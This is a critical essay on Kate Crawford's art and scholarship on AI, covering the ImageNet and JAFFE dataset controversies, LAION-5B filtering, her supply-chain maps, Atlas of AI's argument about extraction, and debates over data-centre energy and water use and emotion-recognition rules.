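The second step turns something close to Crawford and Paglen's argument about photographs into a measurement. The measurement is rough, since "daughter" scored a perfect 5 although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It was right 89% of the time about "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because search engines had supplied pictures of old artefacts. This result supports the essay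 better than most of the viral selfies did, because it shows that a system can score well on a category that no photograph of a person could depict.

The two groups still disagreed about the remedy. Yang and colleagues thought they could make the dataset fairer, though they warned that even a "safe" label might be one that nobody should guess from a picture. Paglen complained to Barber that the January removal came without explanation. He pointed out that people had already downloaded the data, so systems trained on it would stay in use while outsiders lost the means to study them. He and Crawford had kept a backup of the data.

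Barber mainly argued that engineers had rarely used most of these labels. When they spoke of ImageNet, they usually meant the 1,000 categories chosen for an annual competition, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Most research and products used models trained on that smaller set. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist who had studied ImageNet's biases, told Barber that about 15% of the pictures outside the "person" categories also show people. A model might learn from these to associate Black people with basketball, and such associations were more likely to reach real products than "loser" or "snob", which came from the most shocking part of ImageNet, the part the artists had chosen.

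### Lyons's objections

The sharpest criticism came from Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, who had created JAFFE with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. JAFFE is a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen exhibited more than a hundred of the photographs and used JAFFE as the essay's first detailed example of a training set. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) disclosed his personal stake and expressed sympathy with the artists' aims.

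His first objection was about consent. The women had agreed to the use of their faces in non-commercial scientific research. Crawford and Paglen exhibited the faces in Milan, and again in Paris at an event for the fashion brand Prada, and one woman's face was the icon of the essay's website for months. Photographs of the displays spread online, and Getty Images offered one for sale in which a volunteer, by then a university dean, was recognisable.

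According to Lyons, the artists and the Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research. Crawford also said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could ask to have their pictures removed. Lyons replied that consent has to come first. The offer was also little use to women in Japan who didn't know about a show in Milan. This objection is hard to answer well, because *Excavating AI* criticises ImageNet's makers for taking people's photographs without their knowledge. In the same essay, the authors blanked out the faces in some of ImageNet's pictures, so they knew how to show a dataset without exposing the people in it.

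Lyons also complained that the essay misdescribed JAFFE. Crawford and Paglen wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions, and that it rested on a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true feelings. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, explains that the team made it to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception. Sixty observers rated every photograph for six emotions, and their ratings measured the ambiguity that Crawford and Paglen accused JAFFE's makers of ignoring. When the women posed fear, observers gave "fear" the highest rating in only 25% of the pictures. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans saw anger in one of the angry poses.

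Lyons was right about the dataset's origin, but the essay's criticisms apply better to how the dataset was later used. A collaborator soon persuaded the JAFFE team to train a neural network on the pictures, and Lyons co-wrote the resulting 1998 paper. JAFFE then became a popular benchmark. Researchers who train a system on the expression each woman was asked to pose, and ignore the observers' ratings, make some of the assumptions that Crawford and Paglen listed. Crawford and Paglen wrongly attributed those assumptions to the people who took the photographs.

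Neither artist seems to have answered the substance of these objections. Lyons (2021), in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, says he wrote to them in November 2019 and got a vague reply. In June 2021 the journal *AI & Society* published Crawford and Paglen's essay *Excavating AI* (2021) with its text almost unchanged. Lyons complained, and the publisher investigated. That September Paglen responded on Twitter, calling Lyons a harasser and a phrenologist and accusing him of preventing Paglen from showing work.

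In November the journal printed a notice, *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021). The editor had removed the JAFFE figure over "copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about the dataset's purpose. Crawford and Paglen's own clarifications in the notice deal only with captions and references to figures. The removed sentence is still in the version on the essay's website.

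### From labels to thresholds

Crawford's research group, Knowing Machines, later applied the same method to LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion captioned images, far too many to display on a wall. Developers used the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Buschek and Thorp examined it in *Models All The Way Down*, an illustrated web essay that Open Future's *Seeing like an algorithm* (2024) dates to March 2024. Crawford is named in the acknowledgements but not as an author.

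LAION-5B's makers collected pictures from the web and, instead of labelling them by hand, used the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures for blind users and search engines. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, then scored how well each description matched its picture, and the makers kept the pairs that scored above a threshold of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language. Buschek and Thorp found that raising the threshold by 0.01 would have excluded 937,489,831 pairs, or 16% of the collection.

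Critics of ImageNet could point to an offensive label and ask who had added it. For LAION-5B, the second decimal place of a numerical threshold determined whether nearly a billion image-text pairs were included, and nobody looked at the images first. Buschek and Thorp's count of these pairs shows how sensitive the dataset was to the threshold. They did not train a model without the pairs, so their work doesn't show how much the generated images would have changed.

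### Anatomy of an AI System

Crawford's other long artistic partnership is with Vladan Joler, a Serbian artist and researcher who makes large diagrams of technical systems. *Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) combines a map and a 21-part essay about the minerals, labour and data behind a single product, Amazon's voice-controlled speaker, the Echo.

The map runs from left to right and begins and ends in the earth's crust. For example, a miner digs up ore, and smelters and refiners turn it into metal for one of the Echo's components. A manufacturer makes the component, assembly workers build it into an Echo, and distributors ship the device to someone's home. When its owner asks it to turn on the hall lights, the command travels to Amazon's servers, where software interprets it and the company can keep it as training data. The owner's next action is useful too, since repeating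 a question suggests that the first answer was wrong. Eventually the owner throws the device away, and the metal goes back into the ground as waste.

Crawford and Joler draw each stage of production as a triangle of labour, resource and product, an idea they adapted from Marx. One triangle's product becomes the next one's resource, so the finished Echo includes the work done at every earlier stage. The triangles illustrate what Crawford later called extraction.

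The map also compares what people at different stages earn. Amnesty International had reported that some cobalt miners in the Congo made about a dollar a day. Crawford and Joler compared this with the $275 million a day that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gained in early 2018, and calculated that a child in the mines would need more than 700,000 years to earn that much. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares a wage with a capital gain, because the figure for Bezos comes from an index of billionaires' wealth, which rises and falls with share prices.

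The route is also generic. Much of the essay's supply-chain evidence comes from other companies, because Amazon's own chain was so hard to see. Even Intel needed more than four years to establish that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo.

### Calculating Empires

*Calculating Empires* (2023) covers five centuries. One half shows communication and computation, and the other shows classification and control. Both run chronologically, so a visitor can walk from 1500 to the present and compare what was happening under different themes. Prada Group, whose foundation first showed the work, says it contains thousands of individual drawings and texts. Crawford and Joler specify a minimum length of 24 metres and a height of 3 metres. A museum can hang the work as two murals facing each other, bend it into a circle or lay it on the floor.

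Across the four themes, Crawford and Joler follow four patterns: colonialism, militarisation, automation and enclosure (the conversion of shared resources into private property). In *The Overwhelming Now*, their text for the first exhibition, they argue that people who see only a text box or a touchscreen need "a different kind of map" to understand how the systems behind it came about and their harmful effects. The work's starting date is approximate; the Venice Biennale's description begins the story of calculation with al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century mathematician.

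*Calculating Empires* won a European Commission prize in 2024 and a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Knowing Machines reports that the jury for the Commission prize praised the work for asking "how we got where we are today". Rijksmuseum Twenthe in the Netherlands bought the first of six editions, according to Artdaily's *Rijksmuseum Twenthe acquires Calculating Empires* (2025).

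The Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York already owned *Anatomy of an AI System*, a gift from its makers, and had a gallery display inspired by it from May 2022 to November 2024. MoMA (2026) then listed *Calculating Empires* among its new acquisitions. The work is in *Full Disclosure*, a MoMA exhibition about information design that opened on 27 September 2026 and runs until June 2027. These honours are good evidence that curators and juries admire the works, but not that the history in them is right.

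### What a diagram can prove

Some lines on the diagram *Anatomy of an AI System* are easy to test. For example, a line from smelters to component manufacturers means that the smelters supply the manufacturers with metal, which anyone with the purchasing records could check.

Historical influence is harder to draw because officials can develop similar systems independently. If a line on a map joins a colonial census to a modern biometric database without explaining how they are connected, a viewer may assume that the later officials copied the earlier ones. The viewer also can't tell how much the artist left out because it didn't fit.

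Crawford and Joler acknowledge that their maps are partial. At the end of the *Anatomy* essay, they call the map "one way to begin seeing" and the full system "too complex" to grasp. For *Calculating Empires*, they chose an epigraph from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who thought that people never reach the territory itself and have only "maps of maps". These candid statements don't help a visitor tell the well-documented connections from the speculative ones.

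Paola Antonelli, who organised the MoMA exhibition, makes a more modest claim for such work. In Galerie's *The Museum of Modern Art's "Full Disclosure" Finds Beauty in Data*, she says that information designers offer "not absolute truths" but clearly sourced views that leave room for interpretation. Clear sourcing is hard in a mural with thousands of entries. The JAFFE passage was only a few paragraphs long and the dataset came with an explanatory file, yet the error about the dataset's purpose got through peer review and lasted two years. Crawford and Joler invite corrections of a sort. They display *Calculating Empires* with pencils and two large books of its timelines, and at the end of each exhibition they collect what visitors have written.

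## AI as extraction: Atlas of AI in scholarship, teaching and policy

*Anatomy of an AI System* traced a single smart speaker from mining to disposal. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford extends the argument to the whole industry, moving from a lithium mine in Nevada through Amazon's warehouses to the intelligence files that Edward Snowden leaked. According to Crawford's website, the book has appeared in fourteen languages. The Society for the History of Technology gave it the 2022 Sally Hacker Prize.

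### The argument

Crawford calls AI an "extractive industry". Her case has four steps:

1. Building AI takes large amounts of minerals, energy, labour and data.
2. The industry gets these from people and places that have little say in the matter and receive little of the return.
3. Talk of AI as an immaterial, autonomous intelligence hides where it comes from.
4. AI is therefore a form of power, and governments should treat it as one. Correcting its biases is not enough.

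Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and much of the book is evidence for the second. Crawford describes the lithium works, online workers who label data for very low pay, and a US government collection of mugshots, all of people who have since died, that researchers use to test face recognition. The online workers are at least paid, but neither they nor the people in the mugshots had any influence over what the industry built.

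For the third step she uses "enchanted determinism", an idea she developed with her research assistant Alex Campolo. As Jansen and Pooley explain in *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, people treat AI systems as magical because even their engineers can't fully interpret them, but also trust them to predict everyday life with certainty. This combination makes it hard for critics to be heard.

One of Crawford's examples illustrates the last step. Belgrade's director of police ordered 2,000 cameras, with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, to capture faces and number plates at 800 locations. If the software were worse at recognising some groups, engineers could correct the bias, but the police could then track everyone equally well, which wouldn't help anyone who objected to the surveillance itself.

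The first two steps also apply to many other products. Lithium from Nevada goes into phone and car batteries, which would need it even without machine learning. Crawford avoids this difficulty by defining AI very broadly, as a "massive industrial formation" that includes politics, labour, culture and capital. Her definition lets her connect subjects that other scholars study separately, but it makes it hard to say how much of a mine's damage is due to AI.

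### Data colonialism and empire

Other scholars used the vocabulary of extraction before Crawford. In an endnote, she credits Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson, who use "extractivism" for the relation between different extractive operations in modern capitalism. She also cites *The Costs of Connection* (2019), in which Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out their theory of data colonialism.

Data colonialism is mainly about data, whereas Crawford's idea of extraction also covers minerals, energy and labour. But Couldry and Mejias (2021) make a historical claim that her idea doesn't require. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, they argue that companies that turn human life into data for profit are seizing a new kind of resource, as European powers once seized land, and that this is literally a new phase of colonialism, which can happen anywhere, including in rich countries.

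Crawford had warned in her notes that such language can "occlude" historical colonialism. Couldry and Mejias cite her remark and reject it, arguing that their approach brings out the continuities with it. Segura and Waisbord prefer the term "data extractivism" because technology companies don't use brutal physical violence. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers also ruled through law and "scientific" record-keeping. That is true, but colonisers backed those laws with soldiers, so I find the narrower term safer.

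The journalist Karen Hao comes closest to Crawford's wording. Crawford wrote of "the empires of AI" in 2021, and Hao's book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, came out in 2025. Hao has compared the leading AI companies to empires because they claim resources that aren't theirs, exploit labour, control the production of knowledge and present themselves as the good empire that must beat an evil one. The first two reasons overlap heavily with Crawford's argument, while the other two are more about how particular companies behave.

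Hao knew Crawford's book, since Crawford's publicity page quotes Hao's praise for its descriptions of "the earth and labor AI is built on". But in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, her introduction to a series of articles, Hao (2022) named Couldry and Mejias's book as a foundational text. The word "empire" is also weak evidence of borrowing, because the historian Quinn Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, lists four other recent books on technology with "empire" or "empires" in their titles.

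Slobodian thinks the word expresses outrage without adding much analysis. Real empires ruled through local intermediaries and involved exchange, however unequal. Technology gives its users real pleasure, and more than half of Americans own shares in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds. In their reply, *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) agree that capitalism still orders the world and say they are tracing how colonialism led to capitalism's present stage.

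Slobodian's point about shares is also relevant to Crawford's second step, because it shows that the returns reach more people than a few executives. But they are unlikely to reach a cobalt miner in the Congo, who probably has no American pension. The term "extraction" can describe that miner's position without implying that the world is in a second age of empire.

### When copying counts as taking

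In Issues in Science and Technology's *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*, Crawford calls AI "the extractive industry of the twenty-first century" and says that it builds on earlier extractive industries with a new focus on data and labour. Unlike mining, which removes ore from the ground, copying an illustrator's drawings into a training set leaves her with the drawings. This difference matters because Crawford treats data as central to what is new about AI.

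Her best reply is that people can lose something other than the data when a company copies it. The illustrator may lose commissions to a system trained on her style, and she has lost the chance to refuse or name a price. Someone whose face is in a police dataset loses some privacy. Couldry (2023), in *There Is Something Wrong with Data Extraction*, likewise says that the data "landgrab" is not a literal grab of land. Extraction in Crawford's sense requires only that one side takes and the other gets little back, so it can occur even when the resource is not used up.

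This defends the term but somewhat weakens the comparison with mining. Crawford uses "extraction" for a mine that uses up a deposit, an employer who underpays and a company that copies data without asking. These problems call for different remedies. A government can limit the mining, raise the wage, and make the company ask permission or pay for a licence. Someone whose data was copied without harm, and who enjoys the resulting product, may have no complaint.

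### From material costs to net harm

The fact that AI uses energy doesn't show that it does more harm than good. That depends on how much energy it uses, what people would otherwise have done, and what they get in return.

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that their share would reach nearly 3% by 2030. Much of the electricity they used was not for AI. *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI*, Turning Point's review of Crawford's book, says data centres consume 1% to 2% of global "energy". Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so that would be several times the agency's estimate for 2024.

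Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but can use a large share of a single country's. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. This fits Crawford's approach of asking who bears a burden as well as how large it is.

Some of her evidence has not held up well. She cites a 2019 study by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, who estimated that one automated search for a better language model had emitted over 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. Turning Point repeats their comparison with the lifetime emissions of five American cars. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the real figure was about 88 times lower, because Google's researchers had run the search on a much smaller model in efficient data centres.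 Although Google had an interest in a low figure, it also had the records of the search.

Crawford mentions improvements in efficiency only in an endnote, where she cites a 2020 study by Eric Masanet and colleagues. It found that data centres' energy use grew by about 6% between 2010 and 2018, while the computing they did grew by about 550%. Their electricity use has risen much faster since, so her warning about the trend seems more justified now than when she wrote it.

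Crawford also says little about AI's benefits. Jansen and Pooley, who admire the book, reviewed it alongside Frank Pasquale's *New Laws of Robotics* and note that Pasquale covers medicine, which Crawford doesn't. One of his examples is software that helps dermatologists tell malignant moles from harmless ones. A patient whose cancer is found early benefits, even if the miner who supplied the metal does not. *Atlas of AI* makes a strong case that the harms of AI fall unfairly, which is a different claim from saying that they outweigh the benefits.

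### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

The book's most quoted line is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". Crawford told MIT Technology Review (2021) that AI is "the opposite of artificial" because it depends on natural resources and human labour. Her point that AI is material is fair, but she is playing on the word "artificial", which ordinarily means made by people. A plastic chair is artificial even though plastic comes from oil.

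The second half is much harder to defend. Crawford opens the book with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans rarely succeeded when the questioner didn't know the answer, and worked out that the horse was responding to tiny changes in the questioner's posture and expression as the taps reached the right number.

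AI systems now pass that test. In October 2026 an Anthropic model found, without human input, the core of a new method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. Anthropic published the method in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). It is faster than was possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption, so the model can't have picked up the answer from a questioner who already knew it. OpenAI released its own refutation of the hypothesis the same month, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

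Crawford's supporters could defend her with her longer statement that AI systems can't "discern anything" without extensive training or predefined rules and rewards. This is still true, but it doesn't show that a trained system lacks intelligence, since people need years of teaching too. The Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data* reports a milder version of her view, that AI is not intelligent in the same way as humans, which is easier to accept but much less striking.

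The reviewer for AI and Faith read the book as a rejection of the singularity, the idea that machines will far outstrip human intelligence. If that were its main purpose, the recent results would seriously weaken it. But the argument about extraction doesn't depend on the slogan, because a lithium mine uses the same amount of water however intelligent the machine its metal goes into. The third step still holds too, since even a true description of a system's intelligence can distract people from the conditions in which others built it.

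Greater capability makes the power of the companies that own AI systems more worrying, which strengthens Crawford's argument. But it also raises the possible benefits, which makes it harder to justify the refusal she recommends by the harms she documents.

### In the classroom

There seems to be no reliable count of the courses that assign *Atlas of AI*. Open Syllabus' *Dataset Documentation* describes a collection of nearly 33 million syllabi, but about three-quarters come from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, so a count from it would provide little information about teaching elsewhere.

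Individual courses show what teachers use the book for. Crawford comes first in the list of authors for Matthew Gold's 2025 course on critical approaches to AI at the City University of New York (Gold, 2025). CUNY Graduate Center's *Course Schedule* (2025) assigns her introduction for the session "What is AI?", alongside other attempts to define the term. CUNY Graduate Center's *Syllabus*, an outline for another course, on AI literacy, assigns excerpts in its eleventh week, on environmental impact. Its dates are blank, so it may be a template that nobody has taught yet.

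A technology ethics course in spring 2024 assigned *Atlas of AI* under the heading *Extractivism*. According to a warning on the course page, Crawford failed to cite several researchers who had raised some of the book's ideas before her at Data & Society, an institute founded by danah boyd. The complaint matters because the book is widely read, and readers could credit her with other scholars' work. The book has a 45-page bibliography, but the complaint would still have to be checked idea by idea.

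These three examples, two of them from one university, can't show how widely the book is taught, and neither can older surveys. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), by Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard, examined 115 technology ethics syllabi before *Atlas of AI* appeared. It also put social and environmental impact in a single category, so a course on social media and one on data centres' emissions could both count towards it.

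### Refusal and advice to governments

Crawford ends the book by calling for a "renewed politics of refusal". A doctoral student who reviewed the final chapter, in HASTAC's *On Tools and Ploughshares*, objected that Crawford wants movements for labour, climate and data justice to unite but doesn't explain how they could. The reviewer also complained that Crawford cites Audre Lorde's line about the master's tools to dismiss the possibility of using AI for better ends, and suggested publicly governed systems as an alternative.

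According to her website, Crawford has advised policymakers at the United Nations, the White House and the European Parliament, and sits on the AI council of Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. These roles show that officials wanted to hear from her, but not what advice she gave or whether anyone followed it.

Her proposals in *Nature* are also reformist. In *Generative AI's Environmental Costs Are Soaring* (2024), she asked legislators to set benchmarks for energy and water use and to require environmental reporting. She welcomed a bill that Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats had introduced in the US Congress less than three weeks earlier, so her article can't have prompted it. The bill would have created a voluntary reporting system, but Congress did not pass it before the session ended.

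### Water in West Des Moines

One example in the *Nature* article shows how a statistic can change as people repeat it. In September 2023 Matt O'Brien and Hannah Fingerhut of the Associated Press reported on the data centres in Iowa where Microsoft had trained GPT-4 for OpenAI. In July 2022, the month before training finished, Microsoft's cluster took in about 11.5 million gallons of water, about 6% of all the water used in the district, according to the local utility, West Des Moines Water Works.

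Crawford repeated the 6% correctly but wrote, apparently in error, that a lawsuit by local residents had revealed it. She also left out that, according to the Associated Press, Microsoft cooled the site with outside air for much of the year and drew water only when the temperature rose above about 85 degrees Fahrenheit. July is therefore close to the worst case, and the share over a whole year would probably be lower.

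The utility measured water use for the whole cluster, including whatever other work its computers were doing, so neither article shows that training GPT-4 used 6% of the district's water. The report supports the more limited claim that a group of data centres can put noticeable pressure on a local water supply in summer. The utility said it would consider further Microsoft projects only if the company cut its peak use.

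### Rules on emotion recognition

Crawford's other well-known *Nature* article, *Time to Regulate AI That Interprets Human Emotions*, appeared on 6 April 2021. It drew on the book's chapter on the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that a small set of universal emotions can be read from the face. Companies had built products on this idea for schools and employers, although many scientists rejected it. Crawford called for legal protection from unproven uses of these products in education, health care, employment and criminal justice.

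Two weeks later the European Commission proposed its AI Act, which did not include a general ban on emotion recognition. But since February 2025 the final Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may still use the technology, though the Act classes it as high-risk. The ban covers two of the four areas Crawford named, and the other two have weaker rules or an exemption.

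She was one of many people calling for limits on the technology. AI Now's 2019 report, on which she was first author, had already called for a ban on using it in important decisions. The human rights group Article 19 called for a ban in January 2021. That June, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a ban with narrow exceptions, such as some health uses, and Access Now and European Digital Rights later campaigned for one. The European Parliament, which Crawford has advised, then pressed for a broader ban than the one that became law.

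The Act's wording is a better clue to the source of its scientific argument. Its preamble lists the technology's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists had named the same three, in the same order, in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a long review of research on faces and feelings. They found, for example, that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they aren't.
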